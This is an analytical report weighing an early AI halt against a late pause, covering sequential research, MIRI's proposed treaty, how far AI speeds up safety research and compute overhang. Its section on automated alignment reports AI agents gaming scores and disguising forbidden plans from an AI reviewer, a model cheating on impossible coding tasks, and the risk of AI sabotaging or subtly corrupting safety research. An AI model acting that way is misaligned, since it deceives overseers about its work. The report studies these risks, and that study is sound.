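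*Stop AI Now* compares waiting to slow AI to riding a train toward a cliff in fog. The late plan works only if people know where the cliff is, brake before they reach it, and keep anyone from disabling the brakes in the meantime. If each of these had an independent 60% chance, the plan would work about one time in five. Treating the chances as independent is a little unfair to the late plan, since a government competent enough to do one of these things is more likely to do the others. An early halt also requires several things to go right, including an agreement that lasts longer. The essay's author admits to simply hoping that an attempt to stop now would succeed soon enough.

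### Work that more people can't speed up

The case for late delay depends on researchers getting more safety work done per month. But some research may take a certain number of years no matter how many people or AI systems work on it, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

One toy model supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of those years among as many people as they like. The other 100 consist of four problems that can be worked on at the same time, but each takes 25 years of sequential work. Even with unlimited staff, the project therefore takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, an advance that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish, even if it also completes all 900 years of the divisible work.

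A late pause could fail in the same way. If AGI arrived with the sequential work five years short of completion, a pause of 1.3 years would leave it 3.7 years short, even if more researchers were hired.

The history of mathematics and physics gives reason to expect alignment work to be sequential. Researchers often begin with slightly wrong concepts, and it may take a new generation, trained on those concepts but not attached to them, to find better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years near the end won't be enough. One reader objected that engineering, unlike theory, can speed up enormously when a country assigns enough people to it, as happens in wartime. Another replied that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence even in principle, so the problem isn't ready for engineers. People who expect to solve alignment by running experiments on models therefore have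 good reason to value late time, because experiments are relatively easy to divide up, while those who think the basic concepts are missing have more reason to value the total number of years.

The argument still doesn't show that early years are worth more than late ones, because a year added after AGI exists gives steps that must be done in order as much extra time as a year added now. The argument supports early delay only because a late pause would probably be short, so anyone who wants ten extra years has to get most of them earlier.

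### Setting the direction early

A better reason to slow AI early is that some work affects everything that comes after it. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) is about when people should do different kinds of work on threats that could end or permanently ruin humanity's future. Ord's question was about work, but the answer also matters for delay, because delay at any stage is only as useful as the work people can do at that stage.

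Ord begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on a specific problem may find that it was the wrong one, that others would have solved it anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

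Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. People lose less if they correct a field's direction before they have built careers and organisations around a mistake. Early training is useful for longer. Recruitment can compound, since new people recruit others, and Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought labour used for growth or for finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. He also counted work that has to be done in sequence as a reason to start soon, but he was less certain about this than about anything else on his list. The examples he knew from business involved lead times of a couple of years at most.

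As a rough guide to how much growth could matter, Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs a lot of AI safety work, at 10% to 25% a year. Five extra years at those rates would multiply its resources by 1.6 to 3. If the extra years come before the dangerous stage, all of those people and that money are available when it begins. A pause of a few months at the end adds very little growth, and new recruits would still be learning the job when the pause finished.

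Ord's essay only partly supports slowing down now. When he wrote it, surveys suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, so nearsightedness was a serious problem and growth had plenty of time to compound. Both effects are weaker now that researchers can study fairly capable systems. His reasoning also implies that people would gain little from an early delay by studying the details of models that will soon be obsolete, and more by training researchers, questioning the field's assumptions and building institutions. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan together for a wide range of dates, which is a reason to keep doing both kinds of work.

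Forethought expects that if AI research is automated later, governments and companies will have had longer to get used to current AI, and may be using it to make better decisions. But the world would also spend longer exposed to engineered pandemics and great power conflict before any superintelligence could help prevent them. Deliberate delay also wouldn't bring all the advantages Forethought finds in later dates. For example, Forethought expects slower progress after a late arrival partly because a late arrival would suggest that AI is hard to improve, but a treaty that postponed AI by ten years wouldn't make it any harder to improve.

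### A halt that could last decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, considers the debate over which months of delay are best too narrow. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty. It proposes what this report calls early delay, a halt that would begin before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research and could last for decades if necessary.

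The draft sets its limits by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the version that MIRI summarises, anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Larger runs would need approval and monitoring, and those above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, would have a lower limit of 10²³. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would cover even some new models trained with less than a tenth as much computation. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or make the rules harder to enforce, while allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

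The treaty would begin with the United States and China and then expand. MIRI doesn't expect the two countries to sign it immediately. It suggests that they first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then begin notifying each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each can check. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another preliminary text, written after members of Congress and others asked what laws would help.

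Scher and colleagues give several conditions that governments might set for lifting the halt, including an alignment field with a years-long record of solving the problems it takes on, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A pause of a few months couldn't meet the first condition, even if researchers made a major discovery in the first week, because the record has to cover years. The halt would also give governments time to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power, which better alignment research wouldn't solve.

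A country acting late and alone could pause for far less time than this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI to do decades of alignment research in months, though they accept that it might work if developers acted much more cautiously than they do today. The first AGIs might not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. In both cases, people would need either AGIs that really try to help or a way to get useful work out of ones that don't, and they would need good grounds for believing they had succeeded.

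MIRI's argument is less absolute than its slogans. Scher and colleagues say that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. Because they are uncertain how long alignment will take, they recommend preparing for a long halt, which governments can end sooner if they come to think a shorter one is acceptable. One reader agreed that the world might need to halt for decades but thought the paper did not clearly separate this from the claim that it does need to. He would rather do alignment work on the most capable models that people can study at little risk, and he worried that a ban on AI research would slow alignment research too. A second reader thought the distinction between "might" and "does" hardly mattered, because an international agreement would take at least a year and more likely three, and by then AI would already be about as capable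 as was safe.

A long early halt can reduce risk more than a short late one, even on assumptions designed to favour late pauses, provided researchers can keep making progress without stronger models. In Bostrom's scenario with AGI five years away and a starting risk of 50%, a late pause of 1.3 years reduces the risk at launch to about 20%. At his rates, five extra years before AGI with no late pause would leave it at about 30%, so the late pause is clearly better on extinction risk alone. But 20 extra years before AGI would bring the risk down to about 14%, and following them with the late pause would bring it to about 7%. This assumes that the early delay carries over in full and that researchers keep cutting the risk by 5% a year throughout. If they managed only 2% a year during the halt, 20 years would leave the risk at about 26%, and the short late pause would be better again.

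Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until human level to begin even a decades-long delay, because a halt becomes harder to enforce once dangerous models exist. Until then, inspectors mostly need to prevent training, but afterwards they would also need to control what people do with existing models, which requires more intrusive checks. An AI that could do AI research might also get around limits on chips by finding more efficient algorithms. Even without such help, the computation required to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. After three more years at that rate, inspectors would have to track groups of chips about 27 times smaller for the same assurance. The requirement can also drop suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it about sevenfold by itself.

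### What the case depends on

An early halt has to be possible, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common belief that developers and countries can't coordinate, and notes that four of the people caught up in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Her doubts are reasonable, but they don't show that an early halt is possible. The delay must also last until the dangerous stage without using up a later pause that would have been worth more, and people must be able to make progress with the AI they already have.

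The arguments for slowing down now rest on different premises. Dickens argues that a pause now would be easier to carry out than a later one, which is less convincing if governments turn out to be more willing to act later. MIRI argues that a late pause would be too short. This argument doesn't depend on when governments will be more willing to act, but it does assume that alignment is very hard, or at least hard enough that people can't be confident of solving it quickly with AI's help.

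If developers and governments would reliably stop for a year or two at human level, most of the political arguments would lose their force. Companies might be tempted to continue, and their leaders might be inclined to deceive themselves, but they would stop anyway. The arguments about sequential work and about MIRI's decades would still hold, because the pause would last two years at most. Ord's reasons for early work would also still apply, and that work would make the late pause more valuable, because researchers would start it with better methods and more trained colleagues.

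If the late pause could last for decades, the argument about length would also disappear, and the remaining reason to stop early would be the margin for error. One of Grace's readers pointed out that if the world stops well short of dangerous AI, a country or company that secretly breaks the agreement has further to go, and others have more time to catch it. At human level, a violator might need only one more training run to cause a disaster.

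## Whether AI would speed up safety research more than AI development

The case for waiting to pause relies on AI making safety research much faster by then. But the same AI would also speed up AI development, so a later delay is worth more only if developers use their AI systems mainly for safety research.

### Two speeds

Suppose that at some late stage AI makes safety research s times as fast as people could do it unaided, and AI development c times as fast. In a full pause, development stops, so c doesn't matter. Each month of the pause yields as much safety research as s months of unaided work. If s is 5, a six-month pause yields as much as two and a half years of unaided work.

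If development continues, safety researchers still work s times as fast, but they have less time before each new model arrives. A gain in capability that used to take 12 months now takes 12/c months, and researchers do 12 × s/c months' worth of work in that time. The amount of safety research per step of capability therefore changes by a factor of s/c. If s and c are both 5, each step gets as much safety research as before. If s is 5 and c is 10, each step gets half as much.

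A slowdown falls between these cases. If a law holds development to a quarter of the pace it would otherwise reach, the factor is 4s/c. In the last example, this means twice as much safety research per step instead of half.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about AI use inside the company, points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. How much AI speeds up each kind of research therefore depends partly on how developers use it. The case for slowing AI near human level requires them to move AI labour to safety research as well as stop development.

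Bostrom assumes a burst of progress after AGI. Compared with the pace before AGI, this amounts to an s of about 23 for four months and between 5 and 6 for the following year.

### Work that stays at human pace

AI can't speed up everything. People still have to decide what to study and check the results, and some experiments take as long as they take. If 30% of a project stays at human pace and AI makes the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37 of its old time, so the whole goes about 2.7 times as fast. In general, if a share f of the original time stays the same and the rest goes k times as fast,

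overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However good AI gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/f.

| Share that stays at human pace | Rest 3 times as fast | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

The same limit applies to AI development, and developers have already run into it. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes most of the company's code, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also thinks computing power may become more of a limit.

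The answer depends on whether this slow work makes up a larger share of safety research or of development. Nobody has measured either share, but suppose 10% of development and 30% of safety research stay at human pace, and AI makes the rest of both ten times as fast. Development would then go 5.3 times as fast and safety research 2.7 times as fast, so each step of capability would get about half as much safety research as it used to.

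These speeds also determine how likely a late pause must be to be worth waiting for. A month of full pause at the late stage is worth s months of unaided research, and a month of early delay is worth one month if it carries over in full. Someone choosing between a certain early month and an uncertain late one should wait if the chance of getting the late month is above 1/s. That is about 4% at the height of Bostrom's burst, but 37% if s is 2.7. The required chance is higher still because AI already helps safety researchers. If today's tools make them 1.5 times as fast, a late month at 2.7 is worth only 1.8 months now, and the required chance rises to just over 55%.

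### How much faster development is already

Most of the evidence on c comes from AI companies describing their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without humans. One level below the top, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic's count draws on internal records such as Slack messages. By this count, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

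The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people spend time supervising the tasks it leads.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' working time. Agents also succeeded more often in July than in January. But over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says its overall research progress probably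 won't rise as fast as these measures.

The best outside estimate is a guess from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which puts the labour speed-up at about 1.55 times, and about 1.75 times for research engineering alone, with low confidence in both. Its author thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. This is another self-assessment, but it agrees with the outside guess that c is still fairly small.

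In a 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson suggested that AI able to automate all AI research might make software progress ten times as fast, unless bottlenecks such as diminishing returns prevented it. He guessed that software had driven about half of recent AI progress. If the other half, which came from growing computing power, continued at the same pace, AI progress as a whole would be about 5.5 times as fast. To keep up without a pause, safety research would have to speed up by the same factor, which is impossible if more than about 18% of the work stays at human pace.

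### Safety research with a score to raise

AI can already do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten common faults in small AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

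Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent then tried again, and could see the other four agents' scores and code. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

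Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed on three to five public benchmarks. A method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero overall. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

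For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. They also started 30 agent runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

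For this kind of work, s could be large. People still have to choose and validate the benchmarks, but agents can then try hundreds of methods with little help.

Another experiment more closely resembles a late pause, when developers would use one AI model to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best raised the model's alignment score to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published alignment methods use. The comparison probably overstates Sonnet 5's success, because it was working specifically to raise the score on that audit. The audit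 also covers only ten known faults, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that the result applies to alignment in general.

They also explain why s might fall behind c. Their agents could try so many methods because each test was short. More serious faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on something for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. And a fault that nobody has found has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to work towards.

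### Research without a score

Agents have done much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

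The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents lacked judgement. They began with hypotheses similar to the original authors' but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

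Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to another approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers.

These failures could hold back AI development as much as safety research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising a known score. If it depends very little on open-ended research, AI could keep speeding up development while safety researchers still had to do most of their own thinking. If it depends heavily on open-ended research, AI won't speed up either development or safety research much until it has better judgement.

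That wait might be short. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, because the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft. If so, developers could use AI's judgements to train it to produce better research. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Errors that nobody notices

A more serious objection is that AI could produce a lot of safety research that looks convincing but is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, focuses on research tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. It argues that alignment research contains more of these tasks than capability research does. Someone who wants to make a model more capable can train it, measure it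 on a benchmark and adjust. But nobody can safely test whether a very powerful AI would do serious harm by giving it the opportunity. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful one.

Even if every study is sound, researchers can make mistakes when combining them. Suppose they initially put the chance that a new model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) at 50%. Ten papers then each provide evidence that would, alone, halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may together provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 33%. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI to be especially prone to this error, because copies of one model share the same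 training and so tend to have the same blind spots.

They also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those the judges miss. Some won't resemble human errors. For instance, an AI might give a file in a scheming test a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush.

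Later experiments usually expose mistakes in other sciences, but developers might discover a mistake in alignment research only after they had released a dangerous system. An s of 2.7 in the earlier formula assumes that the faster research is right. If flawed research gives developers false confidence and they end a pause too soon, they could be worse off than with no AI help.

Bowkis and colleagues make this argument without assuming that the AI wants to mislead anyone. An AI that does want to could also sabotage the research. This risk is greater in a late pause than an early one, because a late pause relies on more capable AI whose safety is still in question.

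Experiments so far have found some cheating but little that succeeded. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by luck, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewing proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Cheating can be much more common under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks.

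People who expect AI to help can reply that it already helps with narrow, checkable safety tasks, as the work on the ten faults shows. Bowkis and colleagues don't dispute this. They describe an early stage of automation in which agents run experiments and look for misbehaviour while humans choose the targets and decide what the evidence means. A developer who worked this way during a late pause could have much more evidence by the end of it. The pause would also give human reviewers more time to check the work.

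The reply is convincing for known faults that researchers can measure, but it doesn't establish that AI can speed up the final judgement of whether a model is safe, which a developer needs before it restarts. Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to improve AI's work on such judgements. One is to train it on similar tasks that people can check, and hope the skill carries over. The other, called scalable oversight, includes breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Both have unsolved problems, but researchers could work on them with today's models. For example, they could test which methods help non-experts correctly judge AI's answers to questions that only experts can answer. Better ways of checking would make AI labour more useful in a late pause.

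### Philosophy and strategy

Some questions people hope to settle during a pause, such as what values advanced AI should have or when it would be wise to restart, are even harder to check than alignment research. In the 2026 online exchange about pausing now or later, the participant who doubted AI's help with philosophy and long-range strategy feared that it could make both worse. AI's ability to produce plausible arguments and persuade people that their own bad ideas are good might improve faster than its ability to find the truth. This participant wanted to pause now and use the time to make AI competent in philosophy and strategy, so that any later pause would be more productive.

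The other participant answered that AI systems had so far been fairly good at these skills, and questioned whether anyone could bring the skills up to human level with today's AI. They also thought a slowdown would be better than a pause for building philosophically competent AI, because developers could fix problems as they arose.

This answer is partly fair, since people can't train a skill into a model that isn't capable of it. But a model that is fairly good at philosophy isn't enough if people can't tell its good arguments from its bad ones, and neither participant offered a way to test whether they can. The closest evidence, from Kirgis and colleagues, somewhat supports the worry about strategy, because their agents failed mainly at deciding which ideas to pursue and when to change course. OpenAI likewise found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its researchers'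 agents produced.

### Who gets the AI labour

Most research computing power now goes to AI development rather than safety. Mint reports that in one week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research and development computing power to safety. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted computing power as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

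Safety's share is so small that if Anthropic moved a tenth of this computing power from development to safety, safety would have about 2.7 times as much as before, and development would lose only about 11% of its own. In a full pause on development, safety could have up to 17 times its original amount. Useful research would grow by less, since people would still have to choose the questions and check the answers. A developer could make the smaller transfer without waiting for a pause or for human-level AI.

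A pause also wouldn't guarantee that labour moves to safety research. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Some of the displaced training and experimentation apparently moved to models that the restrictions didn't cover.

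This is one company's account of a single week, and OpenAI hadn't designed the restrictions to move resources into safety. In the preceding weeks, when it had paused some training after a security incident, most of its Astra-class experiments did test safety and security improvements. A late pause could have either effect, depending on what developers are allowed to do with the computing power it frees. If the pause stops work on only the most capable model, development may continue on the others with AI's help, and safety researchers will gain much less than s months of work for each month of delay.

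## Whether time gained early is still there at the end

An early delay could do harm if a month near human level is worth several months today. Developers may make up for lost time once a pause ends. If they do this close to the dangerous stage, the pause trades some of the most valuable months for less valuable ones.

### The break-even point

In a 2023 comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post that criticised him for defending safety work that also made AI more capable, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. Companies raise their spending gradually, chips take time to improve, and people need time to train and to build products, so better models today can't speed everything up equally. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later, which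 breaks even if a later year is worth two years now. Grace had included a version of this idea in her 2022 list of objections to slowing AI.

The same reasoning works for delay. Let k be the carry-over and v the number of early years that one late year is worth. Delaying AI by a year now adds one early year, but dangerous AI arrives only k years later, so people lose (1 − k) years at some point after the delay ends. If they lose that time near the end, the net gain, measured in early years, is

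1 − (1 − k) × v

The delay is worthwhile only if v is less than 1/(1 − k).

| Carry-over (k) | Late time lost per year of early delay | Early delay pays if a late year is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 years | 1.25 early years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 years | 2 early years |
| 0.8 | 0.2 years | 5 early years |

If a late year is worth 1.8 years now, as in the earlier example of AI-assisted safety research, an early delay is worthwhile if more than about 44% of it carries over. At the rates Bostrom assumes for the year after his initial burst, more than about 80% would have to carry over.

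Christiano thought most of the safety community's work in 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. If a late year were worth ten early ones, early delay would need a carry-over above 0.9 to do net good. At his own estimate of a half, a one-year delay would do as much damage as losing four early years. Yet he concluded that faster progress was probably net negative, meaning that delay probably helped. These views are compatible because he thought the average gap was smaller than tenfold. He guessed that faster progress had stopped being helpful around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later decide that progress in 2023 had still been worth speeding up.

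These are one person's guesses. Also, v should shrink as AI approaches the dangerous stage, because "now" becomes more like "late". Christiano himself said that faster progress could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI were very close.

The formula also makes a pessimistic assumption about when the time is lost. If a pause ends years before the dangerous stage, developers may finish catching up while their models are still fairly harmless. The months lost would then be worth about as much as the months gained, and even a carry-over of 0.2 would leave a small benefit. The worst moment to lift a pause is just before the dangerous stage. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, makes a similar point about a six-month pause on large training runs and calls such a pause neutral at best. But that judgment counts only time in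 the "critical window", when preparation does the most good, and treats six extra months before it as worthless.

People also can't lose more late time than the late stage would have lasted, which is 18 months in Gan's scenario. Even if a ten-year early halt made developers rush through that stage almost instantly, people would gain ten early years and lose 1.5 late ones, so the halt would be worthwhile if a late year were worth less than 6.7 early years. A one-year halt with a carry-over of 0.2 would be worthwhile only if a late year were worth less than 1.25 early years. The objection is therefore strongest against short early pauses and much weaker against halts that last decades, like the one MIRI proposes. Counting years understates one danger, though. If people need several weeks to notice that an AI system is out of control and shut it down, the last few weeks are worth far more than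 the average.

### What builds up during a pause

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* claimed that small early advances compound and so bring catastrophe much closer. One reader pointed out that this doesn't follow from the exponential curve the post used. If the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, a discovery worth a year of progress brings every later date forward by exactly one year. By the same reasoning, a year-long pause in which nothing improves pushes every later date back by a year. The final delay is shorter than the pause only if something keeps improving during the pause.

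In practice, some of the time gained early would remain at the end, and how much depends on what the pause stops. For a rough calculation, take Davidson's guess that software has driven half of recent AI progress and growing computing power the other half. Suppose governments halt all AI research for a year while factories keep making chips. When the halt ends, developers have the chips they would have had anyway, but their software is a year behind. Overall they are half a year behind, so the carry-over (the share of the delay that remains) is 0.5, the same as Christiano's guess. If the halt also stops chips from improving and accumulating, the carry-over is close to one. If governments only cap the size of training runs, both chips and software keep improving, and the carry-over could be close to zero.

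A cap on training runs still allows a lot of research. According to felipecalerof, final training runs use only about 10% of the computing power companies use for research and development. Companies could use the other 90% to look for better methods, then apply them all when the cap ended. One commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post that defends pauses, thought that pausing only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem.

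If chip production is limited, less hardware accumulates, and developers would find the lost time harder to recover. Another commenter on the same post argued that if a large chip factory opens five years late, nobody can make up the delay as quickly as they could with software. Christiano expected developers to catch up especially quickly on training from human feedback and on getting models to write out their reasoning, because these ideas are fairly obvious and don't take long to adopt. Limiting chip production would also affect the many uses of chips outside frontier AI, and felipecalerof expects a ban on new factories to have severe economic consequences.

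Some measures create little overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the examples of making computing power more expensive and slowing the spread of ideas. A developer that can't afford more chips doesn't have a stock of them to use when a rule changes. A ceiling on training runs that rises gradually is also safer than one that stays fixed and is then removed, because developers use up some of the accumulated resources as the ceiling rises.

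All of this assumes that a delay changes only when dangerous AI arrives. In their reply to Christiano, the critics argued that it could also change what kind of AI people build. They thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had committed the field to large general models, and that researchers might otherwise have chosen a safer approach. But a pause that stopped only large language models could make research more dangerous, because developers might turn to designs whose reasoning people can't read.

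### Belrose's version of the objection

The best-known overhang argument is in Belrose (2023), *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She expects any realistic pause to exempt hardware research, because consumer electronics and ordinary science depend on the same chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause and 256-fold over twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train much stronger models.

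Belrose thinks almost all the risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps of this kind, because researchers normally use well-tested models to help align slightly better ones. She doubts that phasing out the pause carefully would solve the problem, because the countries inside it would come under pressure to end it quickly as countries outside it caught up.

Estimates of the overhang vary widely. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that after three years, developers could train with the equivalent of about 32,000 times as much computing power, multiplying 64 for better chips by 64 for better methods and 8 for bigger budgets. Belrose's trend would give only 2.3 for the chips. If the computation needed for a given ability also fell to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues report, the total would be about 500. That is still a very large increase, but most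 of it comes from methods and money rather than the hardware Belrose emphasizes.

David Manheim replied that nobody was proposing a pause followed by the removal of all limits. He agreed that such a policy would make a sudden jump more likely, but he wanted governments to use any pause to set up permanent international rules. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee that anything will follow it. Manheim is right that the objection doesn't apply to rules that last. But people who want an early pause should say what will replace it, because Belrose is most likely to be right about a pause that simply expires.

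*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies differently, arguing that a pause would slow down the inputs too. Companies would order fewer chips, investors would fund less research, and fewer people would enter the field. Rebuilding these would take time, and some steps have to happen in order. The post argues that an overhang leaves people less time near the end only if developers use it up faster than they would otherwise have passed through the dangerous stage. If that stage would have taken two years, they would have to use up the overhang within months.

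Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives some support for this. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in computing power at once, and would rather fund tenfold increases and check the returns each time. Building at larger scales also takes longer. But these limits apply to data centres that nobody has built yet. If companies spend a pause building data centres to serve customers, they can switch the chips in them to training when it ends.

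Companies would probably keep adding computing power during a training pause. In a 2026 memo quoted in Futurism's *Bragging Rights*, OpenAI described computing power as a constraint on its products. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, even freezing AI at its 2026 level would lead to changes on the scale of the internet over 20 years. A training pause today would therefore reduce demand for chips much less than *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2023) assumes.

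### Whether other technologies caught up

If overhang were common, the history of technology should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event interrupted a clear trend and unusually fast growth followed, back to the old trend. The researcher found no good example.

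The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after an outside interruption. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and it didn't properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Optical cables did return to their old trend after a pause, but technical difficulties caused that pause, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a legal ban.

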